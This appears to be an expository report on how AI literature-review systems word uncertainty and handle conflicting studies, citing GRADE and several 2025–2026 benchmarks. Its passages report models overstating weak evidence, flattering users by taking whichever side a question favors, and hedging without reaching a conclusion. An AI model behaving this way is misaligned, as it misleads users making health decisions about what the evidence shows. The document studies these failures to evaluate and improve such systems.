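The word "may" in a summary can reflect different kinds of uncertainty, so the user can't tell from it what to do next. If the evidence is weak, more reading won't help, and the user has to decide without a firm answer. If the system may have misread a table, the user can check the paper. If the search was thin, the user needs another search.

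Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, describes a case in which an AI agent's poor search made the evidence look weak. He gave four agents 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. For one question, an agent read a Cochrane review from 2020 whose record referred to newer ones. It didn't look for them and reported low-certainty evidence, but the current review has high-certainty evidence that the treatment makes no difference. A user would have concluded that scientists didn't know the answer. The conclusion had changed for 11 of the 29 questions where Gumus could compare the current review with an earlier Cochrane version.

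A system can report each uncertainty separately. For its reading, it can show the passage it used and disclose whether it had the full text. For its search, it can list where it looked and even estimate what it missed. If two independent searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ relevant papers, with $m$ papers in both, the total number is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one search finds 40 papers, another finds 30, and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 60, of which the searches found 50. The true total is probably higher, because two searches by the same system tend to miss the same paywalled papers. Medicine already has a standard vocabulary for the strength of evidence.

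### GRADE and its wording

Most systematic reviewers in medicine rate certainty with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They rate each outcome separately, so a drug can have high-certainty evidence on falls and very low-certainty evidence on side effects.

Randomized trials start at high certainty. Observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to people without assigning their treatment, start at low. *Guidelines on diagnosis and management of gastroesophageal reflux disease*, from two Italian pediatric societies, lists the usual reasons for changing the rating. Reviewers lower it for

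- risk of bias in the studies;
- inconsistency, meaning differences between results that nobody can explain;
- indirectness, when the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in the question;
- imprecision, when there are too few people or the confidence interval is too wide;
- publication bias, when researchers may have left unfavorable results unpublished.

Observational findings can warrant more certainty if the effect is very large, if larger doses have larger effects, or if the remaining flaws would probably have hidden the effect rather than created it. This is how observational research can justify saying firmly that smoking causes lung cancer, although nobody has randomly assigned people to smoke.

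Each level has its own wording, which Gumus also used to score the agents:

| Certainty | Wording |
|---|---|
| High | The drug reduces falls |
| Moderate | The drug probably reduces falls |
| Low | The drug may reduce falls |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the drug's effect on falls |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses two scales. One expresses confidence, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. The other ties words to probabilities, so that "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. In GRADE, "likely" means "probably" and has no number attached, so an LLM that copies "likely" from an IPCC report into a health summary changes the word's meaning.

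GRADE can be adapted for other fields. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of AI engineering methods, starts observational comparisons of performance at low certainty, and its final ratings for them are all low or very low.

### An invented example

Imagine a trial of a drug to prevent falls among older patients at one hospital. Of the patients who didn't take the drug, 30% fell. The risk ratio was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.03. Multiplying the 30% by these numbers gives the risk with the drug:

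$$0.30 \times 0.80 = 24\%, \qquad 0.30 \times 0.62 = 18.6\%, \qquad 0.30 \times 1.03 = 30.9\%$$

The best estimate is that 6 fewer patients in 100 fall, with an interval from about 11 fewer to 1 more. The benefit also depends on how common falls are. On a ward where only 10% of patients fall, the same ratio means 2 fewer in 100.

The trial starts at high certainty, and we assume the researchers ran it well. *Effects of Photobiomodulation on Metabolic, Inflammatory, and Neurological Outcomes*, a review of light therapy for diabetes, lowers the rating if the interval includes 1, as it does here. *Effects of rehabilitation and behavior change interventions on physical capacity*, a review about recovery from back surgery, lowers it if there are fewer than 400 people or if the two ends of the interval would lead to different recommendations. The trial is large enough, since an interval this wide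 implies about 330 patients in each group, but a doctor who believed the 18.6% would prescribe the drug and one who believed the 30.9% would not. Under either rule, the rating falls to moderate.

If the user is asking about older people who live at home, the evidence is also indirect, and its rating drops to low. The trial therefore supports "probably reduces" for patients like those in the hospital, but only "may reduce" for people at home. An AI system needs to know which group the user is asking about to choose the right wording.

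"The drug prevents falls" omits who took part, how large the effect was and the chance that there was none. It might even lead a reader to expect that nobody on the drug falls, when 24 in 100 did. A faithful version for the user asking about people at home would be:

> The drug may reduce falls in older people living at home (low certainty). In the one trial found, at a single hospital, 24 in 100 patients fell with the drug and 30 in 100 without it. The results are compatible with between 19 and 31 in 100 patients falling with the drug.

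A system could describe what it read and how it searched in a note such as "figures from the full text; one search, open-access papers only". Even if there is room for only a few words, "the drug may reduce falls in older people" is much better than "the drug prevents falls".

### Summaries that are broader than their sources

The best-known study of such changes, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), is now mostly of historical interest. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts. Most were summaries of abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were of full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it was a *generic* (a statement about a whole category with no "some" or "most", such as "statins reduce heart attacks"), described the result in the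 present tense, or recommended an action.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the LLMs' summaries of those abstracts contained one under each instruction.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
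| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report overgeneralization rates of 26% to 73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, which are the figures left after subtracting the original 20. They call the Claude models the most faithful because those models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts, almost the same result as ChatGPT-4.5, which they count among the models that overgeneralized.

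Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies backfired, raising the overall odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Of the models tested with this instruction, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one. This explanation is a guess, and they tried only one wording of the instruction. They also propose that developers have their systems request summaries in the past tense, which would address the problem more directly.

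For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarize new research for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the LLMs' summaries as for the experts' (3.06 to 7.70). This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so if 40% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, about 76% of the LLMs' would.

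A summary has to leave things out, but that doesn't have to make its claims broader. The *Journal Watch* summaries also left things out, and they were not significantly broader than the articles. A narrower claim doesn't always take more space, either. Summarizing a trial of dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes, LLaMA 3.3 used an 18-word sentence to call the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The trial's finding on blood sugar fits in 16 words: "Over 26 weeks, dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo in youths with type 2 diabetes."

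A better objection is that a broad claim can be true. Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether the original papers had made the broader statements, not whether the evidence justified them. That is a fair test for a summary of one paper. But an AI literature reviewer that has read twenty sound trials of statins may have good grounds for generalizing in the present tense, even if each trial's report used the past tense.

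### Abstracts and spin

An LLM can also copy an abstract faithfully and still mislead, because authors often write more boldly there than in the rest of the paper. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an LLM rate how strongly authors stated their main result in different sections of about 14,000 articles from eight journals. The discussion was the most cautious section in six, but the humanities and social science journals showed little difference. The result is only suggestive because Thelwall used one LLM and one publisher, but it matters for a system like OpenScholar, which gets only the abstract of a paywalled paper.

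*Spin* is wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite research that found spin in about 60% of abstracts of trials whose main result was not statistically significant. They tested 22 LLMs on 30 such abstracts about cancer, using both the original of each and a version that earlier researchers had rewritten to remove the spin.

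The models could often recognize spin when asked. They were right 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. But spin still raised their ratings of a treatment's benefit, which averaged 3.38 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale for the original abstracts than for the rewritten ones. For human experts in an earlier study, the difference was 0.71. Spin also carried over into the models' plain-language summaries.

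A single prompt asking a model to look for spin and then rate the benefit cut the difference to 1.14. An AI literature reviewer could do this automatically. The prompt helped less on a second set of 150 abstracts from other specialties, though an LLM had written the versions of those abstracts without spin, perhaps not very well.

Removing spin can also introduce an error. In one trial of two breast cancer treatments, the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the disease progressed in the two groups, was 0.92, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.14. The original authors concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as treatment B. In the rewritten version, treatment A "was not more effective". The interval fits both a useful benefit and a modest harm, so the trial establishes neither. A system trained to prefer the rewritten sentence would learn to replace an optimistic overstatement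 with a pessimistic one.

The models that Yun and colleagues tested are all old, but a similar weakness appears in newer ones. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asked models including GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6 to judge research proposals. The models rated as sound about 74% of the proposals that expert reviewers had found weak. Sometimes they identified a weakness but gave it too little weight. Judging a proposal is a different task from reading a trial, so this is only indirect evidence about spin.

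### How readers understand general statements

Even a summary that repeats the scientists' own words can mislead if the reader understands them differently. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge. Participants used a five-point scale to rate how widely it applied and how credible it was. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 did the same task.

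Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated the generics as applying less widely than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points respectively. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them as applying more widely than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points. A scientist may therefore write "obesity increases the risk of some cancers" with unstated exceptions in mind, and an LLM may repeat the sentence to a reader who doesn't know about them. The differences are modest, and an LLM's ratings don't show what it will write in a summary, but the results fit the earlier finding that LLMs tend toward broad conclusions.

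Past-tense versions seemed slightly more credible than generics, so developers need not worry that careful wording will make users trust their systems less. Asked how best to report a finding, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, and the reason given in one response was that hedging "can dilute the message".

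### Newer agents and Cochrane's conclusions

More recent tests compare AI-written answers with the conclusions of Cochrane reviews. In the main part of Gumus's test, the agents could find and read the review itself, and did in most runs. They named a certainty level within one step of Cochrane's in 96% to 98% of runs. But an agent that always answered "moderate" would have met that standard on 55 of the 65 questions, and an agent that had read the review could have copied its rating.

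The agents then often ignored the rating when they described the effect. Depending on the agent, the wording didn't match the certainty in 19% to 33% of runs. Typically an agent reported low certainty and then stated the effect as a plain fact. This happened most where a hedge was needed:

| Certainty in the Cochrane review | Runs with mismatched wording |
|---|---|
| High | 10% |
| Moderate | 29% |
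| Low | 48% |
| Very low | 5% |

Among answers with mismatched wording, 78% were too strong. Even when the agents had read the review, 18% of their answers overstated its conclusion. Many of the overstatements described low-certainty evidence with sentences such as "the treatment makes little or no difference." Gumus leaves open whether these should lose points. They probably should, because a nurse who reads that a treatment makes no difference may stop using it.

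When Gumus hid the Cochrane reviews from the agents, their usual error was to understate certainty. Of 17 poor answers that he had coded, 10 understated it and 2 overstated it. The agents mostly reported the evidence they could find, which was less than the Cochrane reviewers had. All four agents were open-weight models that ran on a laptop, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest commercial systems. The percentages are also uncertain because an LLM did the grading and physicians have yet to check the scoring rules.

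In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested commercial systems on 268 questions from Cochrane reviews. They split each answer into single facts and checked them against the review. Google's AI Overviews contradicted the review at least once in 56% of answers, and OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, did so in 51%, although both could have found the review online. When Jung and colleagues hid the reviews from research agents, the best agent scored 0.337 out of 1 on a measure that combines correctness and coverage. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 0.411.

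These scores make the systems look somewhat worse than they are, because true statements count against them if they aren't in the Cochrane review. The two doctors who labelled a sample of the facts also agreed on the correctness of only 69% of them. The individual mistakes are more informative. Jung and colleagues read 20 of the agents' logs closely and found that the agent made mistakes while combining the evidence in 18 of them. For instance, some agents overstated evidence that Cochrane reviewers had called very uncertain.

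### Whether models can rate certainty themselves

When no review covers a question, the system has no GRADE rating to copy and has to judge the studies itself. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and Sun (2025) gave 24 LLMs the studies that human reviewers had used. Most of the models were overconfident, and none showed the human experts' skepticism toward weak studies.

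LLMs do better at some of the steps in a rating. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found that the model agreed with human reviewers on a trial's overall risk of bias more often than some pairs of reviewers agree with each other. The best pairs agree about 80% of the time, which is more often than the model did. *GUIDE* (2026), a system for drafting clinical guidelines, has two AI agents rate certainty in parallel and sends their disagreements to experts. This saves the experts time, but they never see a mistake that both agents make.

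Other parts of a rating depend on what people care about. A group developing an AI tool for GRADE says on the website of the EBHC Conference, a meeting on evidence-based health care, that a human must still specify, among other things, the threshold, meaning the size of effect that the rating is about. In the invented trial, the certainty that the drug reduces falls at all is moderate for the hospital's own patients. The certainty that it doesn't cause more than 2 extra falls per 100 patients is high, because the whole interval lies below that. Neither rating is more correct, so an AI system that prints "moderate certainty" should also state which claim the rating applies to.

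### Calibration

A system could instead attach a probability to each claim. These probabilities are useful only if they are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the claims given an 80% probability turn out to be right. According to a review that Gumus cites, only 1.2% of studies of LLMs in health care measured calibration or uncertainty. The tests against Cochrane reviews show overconfident wording, but they don't measure calibration, because GRADE's levels don't correspond to fixed probabilities.

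Researchers could fairly easily test how well a system estimates the chance that it has misread a paper. They could ask for the probability that each claim matches its source and then have people check the sources. Testing how well it estimates a treatment's chance of working is much harder, because the answer may depend on trials that nobody has run yet. A developer who reports good calibration should therefore say which of the two was tested.

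Calibrated probabilities don't always help users decide which claims to check. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are right. System A gives every claim a 60% probability of being right, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't separate likely errors from the rest. System B gives 60 claims a 90% probability, and 54 of them are right. It gives the other 40 a 15% probability, and 6 of those are right. System B is equally well calibrated, but a user who checks only the 40 doubtful claims will catch 34 of the 40 errors.

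The Brier score captures this difference:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability for claim $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. System A scores 0.24 and system B about 0.11.

### Hedges that tell the user nothing

System A's fault is common in prose too. If every sentence contains "may" and every answer ends with a call for more research, the user can't tell strong evidence from weak. Developers may encourage this if they penalize only overstatement, since a model can avoid the penalty by never committing to a claim. When studies conflict, the models' most common failure is not reaching any conclusion, according to *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026).

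Readers notice empty hedges. One participant in the study by Peters and colleagues said that a researcher "doesn't need any study at all" to say that a treatment might work. The same complaint applies to "may", GRADE's word for low certainty. "The drug may reduce falls" follows GRADE's wording, but without the numbers it could describe a promising trial or hardly any evidence.

Too much hedging can also do harm. If high-certainty evidence shows that a drug prevents strokes but the summary is worded as "may prevent strokes", some patients will decide not to take it. Overstatement seems to be the more common fault when a system has a good review to work from, and understatement when it doesn't. A general instruction to be more cautious would therefore make some answers worse.

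A useful hedge includes its reason. "May, because the only trial took place at one hospital" lets a doctor at a similar hospital rely on the result more than a doctor elsewhere. With "May, because only the abstract was available", the user knows to get the full paper. Developers could test the wording by giving people the same finding at different levels of certainty and asking what they would do. If people act the same way on "may" as on "probably", the wording fails to convey the difference in certainty, even if it matches the GRADE table.

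## What to say when studies disagree

Even when an AI system finds the right papers and reads them correctly, the papers may reach opposite conclusions. The system can then say which conclusion has better support, or report the disagreement and leave the question open. The right choice depends on why the studies disagree and how much stronger the evidence is on one side. The systems tested so far often misjudge both.

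### Apparent and substantive conflict

Studies can give opposite answers because they looked at different things. In one laboratory study, oxidized LDL, a damaged form of the particles that carry cholesterol, made muscle cells from the human aorta release more of a protein called cytochrome c. Another study described reduced movement of the same protein in a type of white blood cell. Both can be right, since the cells differ. This is an apparent conflict, meaning one explained by differences in the studies' conditions. A conflict is substantive when such differences don't explain it, as when two trials give the same drug at the same dose to similar patients and only one finds a benefit.

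An apparent conflict is fairly easy to report. The system states each finding with its conditions, so a user who asks about artery cells gets the result for artery cells. The risk is that the system will treat a substantive conflict as apparent and give the user a tidy explanation that nobody has established. The opposite mistake makes a question look open when the answer depends on which patients the user has in mind.

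No two studies are identical, so anyone who wants to explain a conflict away can find some difference in age, dose or country. Finding out whether that difference caused the conflict usually takes another study.

### False balance and false consensus

People who consult an AI literature reviewer often have to act on its answer. A nurse told only that "studies disagree" still has to weigh the trials, with less time and perhaps less training than the task needs. The answer is also misleading if one side has much better evidence. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of slanted writing, calls it "false balance" to present opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favors one. It traces the problem to journalists' habit of giving both sides to be fair, which suits opinions but not verifiable facts. It also cites research in which false claims swayed readers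 even when a fact-check accompanied them, so a rebuttal may not undo the harm of including a fringe view.

People have worried that AI models will give false balance to please a skeptical user. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this in three open models with questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution. None of the models began presenting the science as one view among several when the user sounded skeptical. Answers from one model, Llama, affirmed the consensus on climate more firmly but rebutted vaccine myths slightly less strongly. Over five turns of growing skepticism about climate, Llama's answers also stated the basic facts less firmly. These models are old and small, so the result mainly shows that good behavior on one topic doesn't guarantee it on another.

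The reason to leave a question open is that a single answer can suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that users can easily take a model's answer for "the scientific consensus" and lose sight of disagreement, partly because many people think of AI as more neutral than human advisers. One example is high-temperature superconductivity, the ability of some materials to conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. According to *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026), an early favored hypothesis explained it by interactions between electrons and vibrations of the crystal. As new materials and methods emerged, researchers split among competing hypotheses, and the support for each now varies between families of materials. A student who was told only one mechanism would be misled about the state of the field, even if that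 mechanism turns out to be right. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) asks developers of research agents to "surface contradictions rather than smoothing them away".

False balance is mostly a danger on settled questions and false consensus on open ones, so a system that always picks a side, or never does, will fail on one kind of question. It has to judge how lopsided the evidence is, and the easiest way to do that is to count papers.

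### Why counting papers misleads

Reviewers who use *vote counting* usually treat each study that finds a statistically significant effect as a vote for the effect, and each study that doesn't as a vote against it. McKenzie and Brennan (2019) call vote counting based on significance "unacceptable" in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook.

The trouble is that a study can easily miss a real effect. Imagine a treatment that works, tested in many small studies of equal size, where the true effect is 1.44 times each study's standard error. A study reaches significance at the usual 5% level if its estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Chance has to add the missing 0.52, so the probability of a significant result in the right direction is

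$$P(Z > 1.96 - 1.44) = P(Z > 0.52) \approx 0.30$$

If a treatment works and each study of it has an expected z-score (the effect divided by its standard error) of 1.44, about 70% of the studies will still miss statistical significance at the 5% level. A tally of significant and nonsignificant results would count those studies as evidence against the treatment. Pooling works much better, because combining $n$ such studies divides the standard error by $\sqrt{n}$ and so raises the expected z-score to $1.44\sqrt{n}$.

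| Number of studies | Expected significant results | Chance that most are significant | Expected z-score after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 16% | 3.2 |
| 20 | 6 | 2% | 6.4 |
| 100 | 30 | about 1 in 100,000 | 14.4 |

With 20 studies, the pooled evidence is overwhelming, yet a tally of significant results will almost certainly go against the treatment. Adding more studies makes the tally more likely to be wrong. This calculation assumes that the studies are unbiased and all available. If journals mostly publish significant results, both the tally and the pooled result can wrongly favor the treatment.

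Of the seven invented coffee trials in the worked example, only Amore-Coffea is significant on its own, by my calculation from the counts, and it found fewer headaches with caffeine. Someone counting only significant results would therefore find one trial suggesting that caffeine prevents headaches and none suggesting that it causes them, although the pooled estimate is 38% more headaches with caffeine.

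Counting only the direction of each result avoids part of the problem, but it ignores the size of the effect and the size and quality of each study. In the imagined literature, about 92% of the studies would find an effect in the right direction. But the coffee trials would split six to one for caffeine causing headaches, which sounds far more decisive than the pooled interval of 4% fewer headaches to twice as many.

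A split tally doesn't even show that the studies disagree. If one study's estimate is 2.0 standard errors above zero and another's is 0.9, only the first is significant. To test whether they differ, an analyst divides the gap between the estimates by its own standard error:

$$z = \frac{Y_1 - Y_2}{\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}} = \frac{2.0 - 0.9}{\sqrt{1 + 1}} \approx 0.8$$

A gap that small could easily be chance. An AI system that described these two studies as conflicting would be inventing a controversy.

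Tallies still appeal to designers because they fit in a small graphic. The search platform Consensus has in the past answered yes-or-no questions with a meter showing the share of papers on each side. Such a meter is a reasonable summary of what the papers conclude, but users will probably rely on it to judge what is true.

### A benchmark that requires a choice

The largest test of how models handle conflicting studies is *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, which Zhang, Ma and colleagues released in November 2026. Its 3,602 questions each come with two to four abstracts from PubMed. Most ask how one thing affects another, such as a drug and a gene. An automated procedure labelled the evidence and proposed a reference answer, and two reviewers checked both. The questions fall into four groups:

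- compatible evidence (1,440 questions), where the model should combine the findings;
- apparent conflict (901), where it should answer for the conditions named in the question;
- substantive conflict (780), where it should choose one main conclusion and report the opposing findings as limitations;
- insufficient evidence (481), where it should say that the abstracts don't answer the question.

Eight models first had to classify each case as compatible, an apparent conflict, or a substantive conflict. On average, they classified 80.5% of the compatible cases correctly, but only about half of each kind of conflict. They tended to find less disagreement than the reviewers did, labeling 34.9% of the substantive conflicts as merely apparent and 29.7% of the apparent conflicts as compatible.

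The models then answered each question twice, once without help and once after receiving the correct group and rules for handling it. An LLM judged whether each answer matched the reference. The table gives the results with help. Its last two columns cover only the answers on substantive conflicts that did not match the reference.

| Model | Matched, compatible evidence | Matched, substantive conflict | Failures that preferred no conclusion | Failures that chose another supported conclusion |
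|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92% | 34% | 32% | 42% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 96% | 19% | 40% | 29% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 95% | 13% | 63% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85% | 12% | 79% | 10% |
| MedGemma-27B | 86% | 11% | 81% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92% | 10% | 74% | 12% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84% | 7% | 81% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 89% | 4% | 89% | 5% |

Across all eight models, 69% of the failures were refusals to prefer a conclusion, and only 1.5% came from misunderstanding the evidence. For substantive conflicts, the help raised the average match only from 12.9% to 13.8%. It made the models commit to a conclusion more often, but their answers then contradicted themselves more often and relied more on reasons the abstracts didn't support. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have an entrenched bias toward hedging.

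### Whether the models should have chosen

Some of the refusals come from the set-up. GPT-6.1 Terra ran with its reasoning switched off, and Gemini 3.6 Flash with as little as possible, though reasoning should help a model weigh four studies against each other. Limited reasoning may not be the whole explanation, since MiniMax kept its default reasoning and matched only 13% of the time.

The models also had little basis for judging which study was better, because abstracts often omit details such as how many patients dropped out. The instructions barred outside knowledge and "quality rankings", which a model might have understood as forbidding it to rank the studies at all. Zhang and colleagues tested clearer wording on only one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had chosen least often. Its matches rose from 6 to 9 in 100, a difference that could be due to chance.

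A larger problem is that the scoring did not accept a justified refusal to choose. Under the rules for judging the models' behavior, an answer that declines to choose fails "even if scientifically defensible". The test of agreement also required a definite conclusion, so a summary that presented both sides without ranking them failed, however good it was.

This would be fair if one side were clearly better supported in all 780 cases. Zhang and colleagues say they kept only such cases, and that reviewers chose by the weight of the evidence. But the reviewers' reported agreement, about 88%, was on whether the label was correct and whether the proposed answer fitted the question and had support. They could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the opposite answer had less support. A better check would have been to give other experts the same abstracts without the reference answer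 and count how often they reached that answer.

With help, the models matched the reference on substantive conflicts 862 times and chose a different conclusion that at least one of the abstracts supported 815 times. So when they chose a supported conclusion, they agreed with the reviewers only about half the time, roughly what picking between two options at random would achieve. Either the models weigh evidence badly or many of these abstracts don't favor one answer, and the benchmark can't show which explanation is right.

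One of its examples is the question "What is the relationship between ANP and renin?" ANP is a heart hormone that lowers blood pressure, and renin is a kidney enzyme that helps raise it. Some of the rat studies supplied with the question, including work on slices of kidney tissue, found that ANP stimulated renin. Others found that it inhibited renin, which is the reference answer.

Physiology textbooks generally describe ANP as suppressing renin, so the reference answer is probably right. But the models weren't allowed to use textbooks, and the benchmark's description of the item gives no reason for preferring the inhibition studies. If those studies used live rats and the others used isolated tissue, a good answer would explain that difference and give more weight to the live-rat studies. If both used similar tissue, an honest reader who had only the abstracts might well decline to choose.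 A system with access to the wider literature should say that inhibition is the usual finding and mention the exceptions.

In another example, the question was whether a genetic variant affects the risk of colorectal cancer, and the reference answer was that it raises the risk. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered that it lowers the risk, citing a meta-analysis among the abstracts, and was marked wrong. Many systematic reviewers would have agreed with Gemini, at least until they had checked the meta-analysis for flaws.

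The benchmark's case is stronger when the conflicting evidence comes from different kinds of study. In one item, preliminary evidence conflicted with a randomized trial, and models often listed the trial only among the limitations, though a doctor would want to see it first. So models do tend to hedge, but the 4% to 34% range is a poor measure of how often hedging was a mistake.

### Tests that reward balance

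Earlier researchers set nearly the opposite rule. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions with results from Google Search and decided what a good answer should do for each type of conflict among the results. It should use the newest page if others are out of date, ignore pages that are wrong, and summarize the views neutrally when there are "conflicting opinions or research outcomes".

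The model examined most closely, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, followed the last of these rules only 36% of the time. Its failures were mostly one-sided answers. When there was no real conflict, it often hedged unnecessarily. It gave a suitably neutral answer 88% of the time when it was told the type of conflict.

Cattan's group found too little balance in models' answers, while Zhang's found too much. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences between the tests. The answer "Two studies found an increase and two found a decrease" would pass Cattan's test and fail Zhang's. The two groups also tested different models, and Cattan's used web pages on general questions while Zhang's used abstracts on narrow biological ones. But scoring doesn't explain everything, because the answers themselves were often one-sided in Cattan's test and undecided in Zhang's. Developers can't assume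 that a model errs in the same direction on every kind of question.

Neither rule suits all of science. Cattan's neutral category includes both "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" and "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?" Neutrality is sensible for the first question, but it could produce false balance on the second, because trials can favor one answer.

*ConflictScore*, from June 2026, also favors balance. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, split an answer into single claims and have an LLM check each one against every source. One of their two scores is the share of claims that some sources support and others contradict. The other averages, over all the claims,

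$$\frac{\text{sources that contradict the claim}}{\text{sources that support or contradict the claim}}$$

A claim that acknowledges exceptions can agree with sources on both sides. For example, "everyone should get vaccinated" conflicts with a page about severe allergies, but "most people should get vaccinated, with exceptions such as severe allergies" does not.

Liu and colleagues had three models write short reports from sources that disagreed, and about half of the models' claims had sources on both sides. Asking for balance changed little. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the share fell from 51.3% to 50.4%, and to 50.2% with detailed instructions. Liu and colleagues suspect that their method hides some of the improvement. A report that attributes one finding to study A and the opposite finding to study B can be balanced, but the scoring program may count it as two one-sided claims.

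The scores also treat all sources as equally reliable, so the second amounts to a vote count. A firm statement that vaccines don't cause autism would score worse if the search had returned a conspiracy website. In one of the team's examples, a model that received feedback about conflicts in its sources changed its correct answer on whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, because several official-looking pages said that it was. (The law bans only importing and selling gum.) Overall, though, the feedback corrected many more answers than it made wrong. It therefore seems useful for prompting a model to recheck its answer, but training a model to minimize the score could teach it false balance.

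### When order or wording decides the answer

A model's choice between conflicting studies should depend on the studies themselves, but it can also depend on which one the model reads first. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six small open models on 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page supporting the right answer and one contradicting it. On average, the models were right 82.5% of the time when the correct page came first and 71.4% when it came second. Reversing the order flipped between 11% and 25% of the answers, depending on the model.

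Without any pages, the models were right 82.4% of the time, so a contradictory pair of pages didn't help them, even in the better order. They had to answer yes or no, so the test can't show whether they would have reported the conflict if allowed to. The pages were ordinary websites, and the effect may differ for scientific papers.

The user's wording also has a modest effect on the answer. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, asked eight models about treatments in positive and negative forms, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?", and supplied the same trial abstracts each time. The two answers agreed on the direction of the evidence in 72.0% of pairs. But when a model received the positive question twice, its answers agreed in only 76.2% of pairs, so most of the inconsistency occurred without any change in wording. The gap between the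 two rates was 3 percentage points for single questions, but nearly 8 in conversations where the user kept pressing one view.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found a similar effect in health questions. Models did best when the question leaned toward the truth, worst when it leaned away, and in between when it was neutral. *FramingQA* (2026) extends such tests to law, finance and robotics.

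Deep research agents can introduce bias in another way, because what they read first influences what they search for next. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models search the studies behind 200 systematic-review questions, with either the supporting or the opposing studies listed first. On a scale from −1 (all opposing) to 1 (all supporting), the average direction of the studies the models read differed by 0.24 between the two orders. A report could therefore rest on a one-sided sample even if all its citations were accurate. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) mentions another test, DeepHalluBench, in which agents favored evidence they saw early or repeatedly.

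Xiao and colleagues reduced the difference to 0.15 with a statistical correction. The correction predicts the direction of the unread studies and gives more weight to a study the agent was unlikely to pick. Users can't apply it because it requires a list of all the candidate studies and a record of the agent's chance of choosing each one, but a developer could log both.

The finished reports can be very one-sided. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave commercial systems 168 debated questions and called an answer one-sided unless it included at least one statement on each side. Even by this lenient standard, 54.7% of the reports from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided, as were 94.8% of those from Microsoft's Copilot. When the team asked GPT-5 about the same debate from both sides, it supported whichever side the question favored.

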